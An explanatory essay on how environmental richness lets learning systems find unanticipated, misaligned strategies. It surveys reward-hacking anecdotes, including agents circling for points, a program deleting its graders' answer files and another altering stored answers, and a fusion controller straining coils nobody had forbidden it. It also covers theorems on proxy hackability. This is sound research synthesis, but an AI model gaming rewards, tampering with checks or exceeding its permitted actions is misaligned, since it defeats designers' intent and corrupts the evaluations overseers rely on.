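# How Rich an Environment Must Be for Unanticipated Misaligned Strategies to Emerge

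## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Programs that learn by trial and error or evolve in populations often succeed in ways their designers neither wanted nor foresaw. A learning program may raise its score by exploiting a bug in a simulator, or by repeating one small rewarded act without ever finishing the task. Researchers have shared such cases for decades, mostly as anecdotes. They know less about how many objects, rules, other agents and intermediate steps an environment must contain, and how hard the task must be, before such a case can occur. The question matters to people who study artificial evolution, who usually want surprises, and to people who test AI systems for safety, who want to find the surprises before the public does.

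One small case comes from Pokemon Red, a Game Boy game in which the player travels between towns, trains a team of creatures and defeats a series of gym leaders. Peter Whidden, a programmer, set out to train a program to play it by reinforcement learning, a method in which the program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. The agent is the program that acts. Its environment is everything it acts on and observes, which here means the map, the rules, the other characters, the screen and the emulator that runs the game. The agent's policy, or informally its "strategy", is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes.

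Beating a gym leader would be the natural thing to reward, but an agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it manages that, and until then it gets no feedback on which actions helped. Whidden therefore added a substitute reward, which Dharna, Lu and colleagues describe in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from AI researchers. The software stored shrunken copies of past screens and compared the current screen with them at each step. If none was similar enough, it rewarded the agent and stored the new screen. A score like this is a proxy reward, the number that drives training, as distinct from what the designer wants. Here, Whidden wanted the agent to explore the map.

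Whidden trained an agent to play Pokemon Red and rewarded it for reaching screens that had no close match in an index of earlier ones. The agent explored at first, and soon left the starting room and went outdoors. Then it settled in one corner of the first town, where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing new screens. Staying there earned rewards with far less effort than walking to the next town. Whidden raised the threshold for novelty so that the animations no longer earned a reward, and the agent went on to the rest of the map. Whidden later released a second version in the code repository *Train RL agents to play Pokemon Red* (PWhiddy), which rewards new map coordinates instead of comparing screens. *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis, Whidden and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that plays through Cerulean City, an early stretch of the game, and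 reports that agents in the experiments still exploited particular reward signals.

Dharna and colleagues argue that the flower-watching required a combination of a reward for novelty, an environment with random animations, and an agent that observes raw pixels. Static scenery would soon have stopped producing new screens, and an agent that perceived only "flowers here", without their exact shape and colour, would have found nothing new in them. This explanation was made after the fact, and nobody tested it by removing the three ingredients one at a time. They add that coarser observations might only recreate the problem at a higher level. Both of Whidden's repairs changed the reward, which suggests that the reward's dependence on pixels was what mattered. An agent that saw every pixel could still ignore the flowers if its reward counted map squares.

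### Unanticipated and misaligned strategies

The flower-watching strategy was unanticipated because Whidden had not predicted it when building the environment. It was also misaligned because it scored well on the proxy reward while defeating Whidden's intention. Since it used a flaw in the reward, it counts as an exploit, whereas an honest solution completes the task as the designer meant. A strategy can be unanticipated without being misaligned, or misaligned without being unanticipated, because the first term depends on what some observer expected and the second on what the designer wanted.

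In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program to search for new experiments in quantum optics. It assembled virtual experiments from lasers, beam splitters and other parts available in the laboratory, and calculated the quantum state each would produce. It saved useful arrangements so that later ones could build on them. Krenn allowed two crystals, each a source of one pair of entangled photons (photons with linked properties). Each pair had three possible joint states, and Krenn thought the maximum was 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions of entanglement. A week later the program found a design with 10, a surprise he welcomed. The design routed the light so that either crystal might have produced all the photons, and the uncertainty about which one had done so added the extra state. Krenn needed several days of discussion with the physicist Anton Zeilinger to understand the design, and the idea behind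 it later linked quantum experiments with graph theory.

In the reverse case, where everyone anticipated the misaligned strategy, researchers had to build the environment that would produce it. A common way to make an agent curious is to reward it for errors in predicting what it will see next. The errors shrink as the agent learns a predictable environment, so it moves on, but they persist if the environment is random. If the reward for an outcome of probability *p* is its surprise, −log *p*, then even a perfect predictor expects a reward equal to the entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*. That is zero for a blank wall and one bit for every toss of a fair coin. In a thought experiment known as the noisy TV, a curious agent is given a screen that shows something random whenever it changes the channel, and it keeps watching.

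The *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested the thought experiment in a nine-room maze with a reward only at the goal. The agent never found the goal without a curiosity bonus, but typically learned to reach it every time with one. The researchers then added a TV and an action that changed its channel. As they expected, learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently in long enough runs. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classifies this kind of TV-watching as reward hacking, the usual term for exploiting a flawed reward.

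The trap is now commonly used in tests. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a grid of 30 × 30 cells, half of which show 200 new random bits at every visit. A predictor's best guess for each of these bits is 0.5, which leaves an error of √200 × 0.5 ≈ 7.07 that training cannot remove. With a curiosity reward from 1991, the agent's model finished with an average error of 7.114 on the other half of the grid, which it could have learned.

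A strategy that surprises one person can be familiar to another, so a count of unanticipated strategies partly measures how much the designers had read. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the noisy-TV problem to papers that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991, some thirty years before the flowers surprised Whidden. Krenn's program rediscovered a technique he did not know, which Leonard Mandel's group had also published in 1991.

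### Three conditions

A strategy can emerge in a trained agent only if it is available, favoured and reachable. It is available if some sequence of actions leads to the result under the rules as they actually run, even if the designer believes the rules are different. It is favoured if the reward or selection process ranks it above the alternatives the search has tried. It is reachable if the search can get to it from its starting point in the time it has. In Pokemon Red, animations such as the flowers made an endless supply of new screens available, the novelty reward favoured those screens, and they were reachable by a short walk from the agent's first room. Whidden's repair left the animations and the distance unchanged but stopped the reward from favouring those screens.

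An exploit can also sit in an environment for years before any agent finds it. One standard task in the dungeon game NetHack asks the agent to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down. Martin Klissarov and colleagues, whose account Dharna and colleagues include, trained agents with an extra reward based on a language model's assessment of progress. The software recorded success 40 per cent of the time, on a task where earlier methods had often failed. But the agents had stayed on the first level, where they killed and ate a yellow mold. Eating it causes hallucination, which makes every monster on the screen keep changing its appearance. Eventually a neighbouring monster looked like the Oracle, and the software counted the task as complete. Klissarov and colleagues suspect that earlier agents, which ran in the same software, missed the loophole because they explored too weakly.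 This is plausible but remains a conjecture.

The three conditions are a way to sort evidence, not a theory. Each is close to a truism, they give no numbers, and they overlap. In NetHack, for example, the extra reward changed both what training favoured and what the agents happened to try. The condition that training favours a strategy is not strictly necessary, since a habit that neither helps nor hurts the score can persist by luck. The conditions are still useful for separating claims about "richness", because the word covers several properties of an environment that can have different effects on which strategies emerge. A gap in the rules makes more strategies available, while a reward for intermediate steps helps agents reach distant ones. A larger world may contain more strategies but make each of them harder to find.

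### Artificial life, open-endedness and two kinds of search

Much of the older evidence comes from artificial life, the study of lifelike processes, especially evolution, in software and other artificial media. Its experiments often set no task. In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray described in 1991, small programs copy themselves in a shared computer memory, and success means only surviving and copying. Ray started it with a single hand-written program. Parasites evolved that exploited the other programs, followed by hyperparasites that exploited the parasites. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) contrasts this approach with the directed search of most machine learning, in which a researcher writes down an objective and optimises towards it. Researchers in artificial life set up conditions and wait to see what emerges. They hope for unanticipated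 results, and "misaligned" may have no clear meaning in their experiments, because a parasite in Tierra does not go against anything the researcher intended.

Open-endedness is the capacity of a system to keep producing novelty. The model is life on Earth, which has perhaps a trillion species of microbe and shows no sign of stopping after about four billion years. There is no single test for open-endedness, and formal definitions differ. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) sorts it into four overlapping kinds: the continuing appearance of interesting new entities and interactions; evolution of the capacity to evolve; major transitions, in which things that once reproduced separately come to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole; and change in what signs mean within a system. The researchers did not agree on the best list, and they concede that "interesting"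 is vague and subjective. They keep the word because of systems like one by Arend Hintze, which generates new entities endlessly, but all of them statistically much alike. An environment can produce a surprise without being open-ended, as with the agent in Pokemon Red, which settled down almost at once.

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of complete policies, scores each on a whole trial, and makes the next generation from altered copies of the better ones. Reinforcement learning usually adjusts one policy's choices in particular situations according to the rewards that follow. The textbook chapter *Evolutionary Algorithms* describes the evolutionary approach as less efficient, because a bad choice in one situation is removed only indirectly, when the policies that contain it do badly overall. But it also notes that evolution sometimes finds creative solutions that other methods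 miss.

The difference is clearest in evolution strategies, a method that now works on large language models. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, start from a model with parameters θ and make *N* copies, adding different random noise ε*ₙ* to each. They score each copy's answers to get a reward *Rₙ*, put the rewards on a common scale, and move the model to θ + α · (1/*N*) Σ *Rₙ*ε*ₙ*, where α sets the size of the step. This update moves the model towards the noise that scored well, without rewarding or penalising individual words in an answer. Thirty copies were enough for models with billions of parameters. *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) notes that most reinforcement learning on language models instead samples different behaviour from a single policy.

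The choice of search method may affect which exploits appear. Qiu and colleagues trained models to answer concisely, using either reinforcement learning or evolution strategies. They report that reinforcement learning tended to hack the reward unless they added a penalty, while evolution strategies did not. They attribute this to evolution strategies optimising a distribution of nearby models, which is harder to hack than a single model. This result covers only one kind of task, and evolutionary searches have long produced exploits too. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated humanoid, trained by a form of reinforcement learning, that slid along on its hips with its feet in the air. They compare it to a six-legged robot from an evolutionary search that flipped onto its back and also moved without using its feet.

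### Three levels of objective

"What the designer wanted" also needs defining, and Ecoffet and colleagues separate three levels. The ideal objective is what the experimenter hopes for, including the unspoken wish that nobody comes to harm. The explicit incentives are what the algorithm actually optimises, such as a proxy reward. Agent incentives are whatever the agents come to pursue when the search produces agents that can themselves learn.

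Their worked example is biological evolution, which they treat as if someone had started it hoping to get beneficial general intelligence. Its explicit incentive, to survive and reproduce, does not include intelligence. The agent incentives are human desires, which stayed much the same while the environment changed. Hunger drove our ancestors to find enough food, yet in rich countries obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does. Sexual desire used to lead to children, but does so less often now because of birth control.

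A misaligned strategy can thus arise in two places. Flower-watching came from a gap between the ideal objective and the explicit incentive, because Whidden wanted exploration but rewarded new screens. This explanation doesn't require the agent to have had goals of its own. Birth control comes from a gap between the explicit incentive and the agent's incentives, since it serves the agent but fails by the measure that shaped the agent. Ecoffet and colleagues expect open-ended search to be harder to control than directed search. Someone who wants an accurate classifier can reward accuracy, but someone who hopes that intelligence will emerge from a simulated ecology can only guess which pressures will produce it, and so is more like an economic regulator than a product designer.

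They regard some departures from the explicit incentive as gains. Love, justice and creativity would mostly disappear, they argue, if people ruthlessly pursued reproduction, so humanity has benefited from departing from what evolution selected for. Much AI safety research instead aims to tie an agent's incentives closely to ours. The human example is weaker support for letting agents depart from their incentives than it first appears, because evolution had no designer to disappoint, and the people who judge the departure a success hold the values it produced. A designer whose agents depart in the same way has no comparable reason to expect to like the result.

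## Gaps in the rules and unmodelled physics

The designer of an environment writes its rules one at a time and usually pictures only a few of the many strategies they permit in combination. A search that tries thousands of policies will find some of the others. This can happen even when the software contains no errors.

### Points that never run out

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game. Most people understand that the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for getting round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent the company trained on those points, on the assumption that a high score would mean a finished race. But the targets reappear some time after they are hit, and three of them are in an isolated lagoon. The agent learned to turn in a large circle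 there, hitting all three just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

If the boat could have hit each target only once, the targets would have led it along the route. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have circled forever if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had lacked a lagoon, though they report no test of this. DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward for steps toward a goal. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that each reward equals the change in some measure of the agent's situation, such as its distance along the course. A boat that circles back to its starting point then loses as much as it gained, so (ignoring any discount for delay) a lap of the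 lagoon gives no net shaping reward. OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, having people rate the agent's play, or inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games, but didn't report that any of these had stopped the circling.

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark built on the strategy game StarCraft II, had a similar weakness. Two small armies fight, and a separate agent controls each unit on one side. The designers rewarded the agents for reducing an enemy's health or shields, assuming that damage would lead to victory. But units of one race, the Protoss, regrow their shields. Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the work, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to spare these units when they could have destroyed them, wait for the shields to recover, and then attack again. Because of this regrowth, the damage available in a battle was limited by its length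 rather than by the enemy's starting health and shields. The designers patched the exploit, but Dharna and colleagues don't say how.

In both games, a source of reward renewed itself through an ordinary rule that worked as the programmers intended. The same thing happened in a 2021 contest for agents that play NetHack. Many high-scoring entrants stayed on the early levels and kept killing monsters, because kills raised the game score, as did descending through the dungeon.

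### Errors in simulators and in the software around them

Other exploits depend on mistakes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from artificial life and evolutionary computation, and in several of them simulated bodies get energy from nowhere. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved the bodies and control networks of virtual creatures made of connected blocks. When he selected for swimming, some creatures swam unrealistically fast by rapidly twitching small body parts.

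The simulator used the Euler method, which calculates each new position as if the velocity stayed constant for a short time step. For example, if a weight on a spring oscillates at ω radians per second and the step has length Δ*t*, each step multiplies the weight's energy by 1 + ω²Δ*t*². This false gain is 0.01 per cent per step for slow motion, with ωΔ*t* = 0.01, and 9 per cent for fast motion, with ωΔ*t* = 0.3. Sims's simulator was accurate enough for the movements he had in mind, and the errors accumulated only in movements he hadn't considered.

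In a later project by Nick Cheney and colleagues, the number of cells in a soft-bodied robot affected the size of the error, because the simulator saved computation by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The search produced robots with very few cells, whose undersides sank into the ground between steps, before the software registered a collision. The software then pushed them back up, and they vibrated swiftly across the ground. Cheney's team removed the exploit by increasing the damping on contact with the ground, raising the minimum robot size and adjusting how the simulator calculated the time step.

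Lehman and colleagues describe other errors of this kind:

| Case | What the designers assumed | What the software allowed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's jumping creatures | A creature has to push off the ground | Knocking two corners of the body together triggered an error that threw the creature into the air | Sims patched the error |
| Robots in the video game NERO | Robots have to walk round walls | A special wiggle carried them up vertical walls | The developers closed the loophole, a bug in the game engine |
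| Robert Feldt's brake for landing aircraft | A low calculated force means a gentle stop | An enormous force overflowed the number that stored it and counted as zero | None reported |
| William Punch's search for low-energy forms of carbon | Atoms occupy different places | All the atoms could sit on one point | Physicists patched the model, the next search broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration |
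| The Atari game Q*bert | Finishing the first level leads to the second | After one sequence of moves the level stayed open and kept paying points, for a score of nearly a million against a previous record of about 24,000 | None reported |

Fixing one exploit may expose another. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some scored well by being tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground, and some creatures' scores improved almost tenfold. These creatures had a heavy head on a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, so the foot swung up into the air. The simulated physics was correct both times, but each scoring rule had a loophole.

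Researchers usually connect a simulator to the learning algorithm through a wrapper, software that passes actions in and observations and rewards out. The StarCraft benchmark's wrapper let the agents command their units only within a certain area. In early experiments without the reward for damage, the scores rose and the researchers thought their agents were learning to fight. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that when the researchers looked at the behaviour, they saw the units running out of the area, at which point StarCraft II's fairly competent built-in computer player took over and fought the battle for them. The designers had assumed that whenever the agents' side won, the agents had been in command.

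Samvelyan's team changed the logic of the boundary so that the built-in player could no longer intervene. Dharna and colleagues point out that the team could instead have penalised the agents for the handover, and say they would then have classed the exploit as a flaw in the reward. Whether a case counts as a gap in the rules or in the reward therefore depends partly on which one the designers choose to fix.

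If the agent's output is a program, the computer that grades it is also part of the environment. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolution, scored candidate programs by comparing their output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test then gave every candidate a perfect score. Later, Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which evolves programs with the help of a language model, produced code that found the correct answer in the computer's memory and altered it to be easier to match. In both cases, the designers treated the answers as outside the task but left them where a candidate program could change them. GenProg's users eventually got real repairs by updating the scoring or forbidding certain actions.

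### Worlds that a network has learned

An environment can also be learned. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber worked with a game based on Doom in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. They trained one neural network to compress the game's frames and another to predict how the compressed frames would change. Together these formed a world model, an imitation of the game that can run in its place. A small controller then practised entirely inside the imitation. Ha and Schmidhuber hoped that a policy that did well there would also do well in the real game.

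Dharna and colleagues recount that in some runs the controller moved in a way that kept the monsters from shooting any fireballs. Even when a fireball had begun to form, the controller's movements extinguished it, which no player can do in Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that such policies lead the model into situations unlike its training data, where its predictions are wrong. The controller also received the predicting network's hidden state, the internal numbers the network uses to make its next prediction. This is like letting a player read the game engine's memory as well as see the screen. With this access, training could more easily find movements that manipulated the predictions.

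Ha and Schmidhuber responded by making the model's predictions more random, which made tricks that relied on one exact response less dependable. This makes exploits harder but doesn't remove the errors behind them. A programmer can find and correct the faulty line in a hand-written simulator, but a learned model may be wrong wherever it had little training data, and the designer has no list of those places.

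### A rule that hid a way of moving

Designers also rule out strategies, sometimes without knowing which ones. In a standard simulated task, a humanoid robot must walk forward as fast as possible, and the trial ends if its torso drops below a set height. Ending the trial early saves computing time and makes learning easier. Without the rule, a policy that walked well for ten seconds and then thrashed on the floor would be penalized for wasted energy, and the training method would undervalue its good early steps.

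Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed this rule to see what would happen. Their method searched for many gaits and sorted them by the fraction of time each foot spent on the ground. They had thought a fraction near zero for both feet was impossible. Without the reset, the humanoid fell over at once and learned to slide along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground.

The simulated physics always permitted the slide, but the reset would have ended any trial before the slide could earn much reward. It did the same to every other gait that keeps the torso low, such as crawling or rolling. Batra's team changed one rule of a familiar task, so the case is closer to a controlled comparison than most anecdotes, although Dharna and colleagues don't give the number of runs. A researcher who saw only upright walking in the normal version of the task might wrongly conclude that the search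 had no tendency to slide, when the reset had kept sliding from earning much reward.

### Circuits in a real laboratory

Physical environments contain effects that nobody wrote down. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio* describes a search for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. Layzell's apparatus could connect ten transistors in a vast number of ways through programmable switches. It had no capacitors, which usually set an oscillator's timing, because the experiment tested whether evolution could produce an oscillator without them.

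The scoring rule took 20 readings over two milliseconds. If *a* is the average strength of the output, *f* its average frequency, *l* and *h* the lowest and highest frequencies recorded, *T* the target of 25 kilohertz and *k* a constant, a circuit scored

*a* + *k* · (*l*/*h*) · (*T* − |*T* − *f*|)

if *f* was above 60 hertz, and only *a* otherwise. The ratio *l*/*h* rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket is greatest when the frequency is on target. Layzell added the reward for strength because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so the search needed something to improve at the start. Even a circuit that put out noise would score. He also foresaw one kind of interference. Mains electricity in Britain hums at 50 hertz, and the 60-hertz threshold kept that hum from counting as oscillation.

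Ten of the 20 runs produced true oscillators within one per cent of the target frequency. But some circuits scored highly even though an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal whose frequency jumped about. They seem to have been amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, and the waves were stable enough over two milliseconds to satisfy the scoring rule. The circuit board's metal tracks acted as an aerial, and an open switch provided the very high resistance that a receiver needs at its input. Longer measurements or a shielded room might have excluded the radios, but Bird and Layzell do not report a fix.

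The genuine oscillators also used their surroundings. Some stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope measuring them as part of their wiring, and failed without it. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones could change an oscillator's frequency by 30 per cent.

Bird and Layzell argue that no simulation could practically have produced the radio, because a programmer has to specify in advance every way the surroundings can affect a circuit. They are right about radio waves, which can't enter a simulation that doesn't represent them. But specifying every interaction doesn't rule out unanticipated strategies, because programmers choose the rules of a simulation without knowing all the consequences. Sims specified every interaction in his simulator, and his creatures still found a source of thrust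 that he didn't know he had put there. A laboratory also contains causes that no one chose, which makes it much harder to guess where an exploit will come from.

Removing an action from a program's options can sometimes protect real equipment. Researchers at DeepMind and a Swiss plasma laboratory trained a program to control the magnetic coils of an experimental fusion reactor. The program kept the plasma stable by using coils meant for another purpose, and this put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The plasma physicists knew to avoid those coils, but nobody had given the program that restriction. They asked the team not to repeat the experiment. The team retrained the program without access to the coils, and it then controlled the plasma without straining the machine.

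### What the anecdotes can establish

Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune worked on both collections, and Dharna and colleagues describe theirs as a sequel to the first. For the first, published in a journal in 2020, Lehman and colleagues asked for submissions on digital evolution mailing lists and chose from the 90 they received. It includes welcome surprises as well as exploits, from elegant table designs to digital organisms that played dead when a researcher tested them. The 2026 collection also draws on reinforcement learning, image generation and language models. Sixteen of its 26 anecdotes are new, and the rest come from interviews, blog posts and papers. It mostly leaves out staged safety tests and focuses on behaviour that turned up while researchers were studying something else.

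First-hand accounts are better evidence than the stories researchers used to swap at conferences, but they contain slips. Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game, whereas OpenAI's post connects it with Universe, its own training software. Dharna and colleagues also write that the StarCraft agents left the controlled area after the designers patched the shield exploit, while Foerster says this happened in the first experiments. Neither slip changes the description of what the agents did.

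A more serious limit is that the anecdotes can't show how often exploits occur. A rate needs a count of surprising runs and a count of all runs, and the collections supply neither. Even *The Evolved Radio*, which does state its number of runs, doesn't report how many produced radios. A call for surprising stories doesn't bring in runs in which the agent did as expected, but many surprises also go unpublished. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers regard them as subjective or as a hindrance to the question under study, and that papers by convention report only the final, successful experiment. Some exploits must also go unnoticed, since in StarCraft the rising scores looked like progress until somebody watched the battles. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, which would help but would still depend on memory.

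EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* is one of the few published reports of a disappointing result. The group assembled about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, but found it harder than expected to get models to use the exploits through reinforcement learning. It suspects that the Qwen 3 models it used tend not to generalise cheating from one problem to another. When the group trained models on examples instead, the GPT-OSS family generalised cheating much more readily. So an environment can contain many deliberate flaws and still produce few exploits, depending on the model.

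A single well-documented anecdote can refute the claim that an environment is too simple for surprises. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks in an environment that consisted only of a series of objects to eat or refuse. The researchers changed which objects were poisonous in every generation, so that each network would have to learn this during its lifetime. Some networks did very well with almost no internal connections and ignored most of what they sensed. The program had always alternated food and poison, so these networks just reversed whatever had earned their last reward. Randomising the order removed the exploit. It had required only one unintended regularity, in an environment with no physics, no map and no other agents.

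Simple worlds are much less informative about harmful side effects. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, observes that most simulations in evolutionary robotics contain only walls and the few objects the task requires. A robot in such a simulation can cheat on its score, but there is no unrelated object, such as a vase, for it to knock over on the way to its goal. To see that kind of failure, researchers have to add objects that the task doesn't need and that the robot can damage.

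## What the theorems say about the smallest sufficient environment

Even the very simple food-and-poison world contained an exploit. A small body of theory addresses how much simpler an environment can be before exploits become impossible. An environment with a single decision is enough for an agent to exploit a flawed reward. Some researchers expect capable agents to pursue power whatever their goals, and whether an environment is rich enough for this depends on how its states connect to one another.

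### When a higher score can mean a worse result

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write both the proxy and the designer's wishes as reward functions. A policy's return is the total reward it can expect, where a reward *t* steps away counts for only γ*ᵗ* of its value. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and an agent with γ near 1 is far-sighted. If *J*proxy(π) and *J*true(π) are the two returns of a policy π, then the two reward functions are hackable when there are policies π and π′ such that

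*J*proxy(π) < *J*proxy(π′) and *J*true(π) > *J*true(π′).

A proxy is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. In Pokemon Red, walking to the next town (π) and staying by the flowers (π′) were such a pair. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy return cannot lower the true return.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, earning a higher reward never leaves the owner worse off, because the uncounted kitchen is worth no more than either of the counted rooms. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two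 rooms.

Rounding can have the same effect as leaving something out. Suppose the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, and the reward is 1 for each. More rooms are then always better by both measures. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the attic and bedroom together earn more reward than the kitchen (2 versus 1) but are worth less to the owner (2.5 versus 3). The house and the robot's actions are the same in all these cases, which differ only in the value of what the designer ignored.

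The safe cases also depend on the robot behaving predictably, because random behaviour can make a safe proxy hackable. Under the reward that counts the attic and bedroom, a robot that cleans the bedroom half the time and otherwise does nothing scores 0.5, and its work is worth 0.5 to the owner. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0, but its work is worth 1.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

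An even smaller example has three policies, A, B and C, and a fourth made by mixing two of them:

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 2 |
| A with probability 40%, C with probability 60% | 2.2 | 1.6 |

Among A, B and C, a higher proxy return never comes with a lower true return. But the mixture has a higher proxy return than B (2.2 versus 2) and a lower true return (1.6 versus 2).

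A single decision between three actions is enough to produce this table. With two actions, a proxy that isn't indifferent between them ranks them either as the designer does or in reverse, and mixing makes no difference because every mixture falls between the two. So a single choice between two actions is enough for a hackable proxy, provided the proxy ranks them in reverse. With three actions, the proxy can rank every fixed choice as the designer does and still be hackable.

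Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy and all policies with sufficiently similar action probabilities. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy in it the same return, then they rank all its policies identically. A proxy that ranks these policies differently from the true reward is therefore hackable, unless it gives them all the same return.

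The reason is that a policy's return is a linear function of its visit counts, the expected (discounted) number of times it takes each action in each state. Return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for taking that action in that state. If two linear functions don't increase in exactly the same direction, one rises while the other falls along some direction. An open set leaves room for a small step in that direction, and the start and end of the step are the two policies that the definition requires.

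The mixture in the table picks a policy once, at the start, and keeps to it, rather than mixing actions at every step. In a corridor, a coin toss at the start sends the agent all the way left or all the way right, while a toss at every step makes it wander. Skalse and colleagues reached the same conclusion for both kinds of policy, but the proof was easy for policies that can commit at the start and needed the geometric argument for policies whose action probabilities depend only on the current state.

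Considering only good policies, on the grounds that a competent learner won't settle on a bad one, doesn't avoid this result. The set of policies within any fixed margin of the best return contains an open set, and so does the set of policies that act almost predictably but explore a little.

Restricting the agent to finitely many policies helps. For any reward function and almost any finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues show that there is a second reward function that ranks the policies differently, isn't constant, and is unhackable with respect to the first. To see why, suppose policies A, B and C have returns of 1, 2 and 3, and we gradually lower C's return. C must tie with B before it falls below B. When they tie, the returns are 1, 2 and 2, as in the table's true column, so the new function ranks B and C equally but doesn't reverse the order of any two policies.

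The word "almost" comes from a minor correction in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. If the set contains A, C and an even mixture of the two, the mixture's return is always halfway between the other two, so making any two of them tie makes all three tie. Even without this correction, the guarantee that some imperfect proxy is safe was not very reassuring, because the designer may not have chosen that proxy and many learning algorithms use policies that behave randomly.

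The open-set theorem assumes very little about the environment. It holds for an environment with one state or a billion, with or without physics or other agents, so it can't be used to determine which environments are more likely to produce exploits. It shows that a misaligned strategy is available and that the proxy ranks it above some better alternative, but not whether a search can reach that strategy or how much harm the strategy would do.

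### Possible and found

The table also shows how a search may avoid a reversal that exists. Suppose a population consists of copies of A, B and C, and each policy leaves offspring in proportion to its proxy return. A's proxy return is never above the population's average, so its share never grows. The average true return is 2 minus A's share, so this average never falls. The mixture of 40 per cent A and 60 per cent C is still a possible population, but selection that starts from mostly B won't lead there.

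Skalse and colleagues define hackability without assuming anything about the path a search takes, because the paths of modern learning algorithms are hard to predict. They concede that the definition may be too strict, since it counts any disagreement between the proxy and the true reward, including complex behaviour that would score very highly on the true reward but badly on the proxy. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way, and its failure to do so isn't much of a worry. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built flawed proxies for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

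In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking in a way that is closer to what people usually mean by it. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and require that the proxy and the true reward be correlated under it. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy, and a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. The proxy in the table is not hackable by this definition, because C has the highest proxy return and no policy has a higher true return than C.

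*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this less strict definition to prove that a repaired reward function isn't hackable under the paper's assumptions. Almost no imperfect reward could be proved unhackable under the older definition. But the less strict definition depends on the choice of base policy, so a policy can fall far short of what the designer wanted and still pass if the base policy was poor.

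### When the rules differ from the designer's picture

So far the designer has understood the environment but chosen the wrong reward. In Ha and Schmidhuber's learned copy of Doom, the reward could be right and the controller could still go wrong, because the copy followed different rules from the game. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theory to this case. A transition model gives the probability of each next state after each action. Two transition models are exploitable if, with the same reward, they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

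The earlier proof doesn't carry over directly because return is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities. An early change in where the agent goes affects everything that follows. The 2026 proof relies instead on how smoothly return varies with a policy's action probabilities. If some small change of policy raises the return under one model and lowers it under the other, the two models are exploitable. If no such change exists anywhere in an open set of policies, the models must rank all the policies identically. So an imperfect model is exploitable on any policy set containing an open set, unless its errors never affect the ranking or one of the models makes every policy equally good.

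There is no matching guarantee for finite sets of policies. The paper's counterexample has two states, two actions and three policies. Under every transition model, one policy earns the full reward at every step, another earns nothing, and the third earns something in between. No model can change that order, so no safe but different ranking exists. The missing guarantee is therefore less alarming than it sounds, because every wrong model in the counterexample still ranks the policies correctly.

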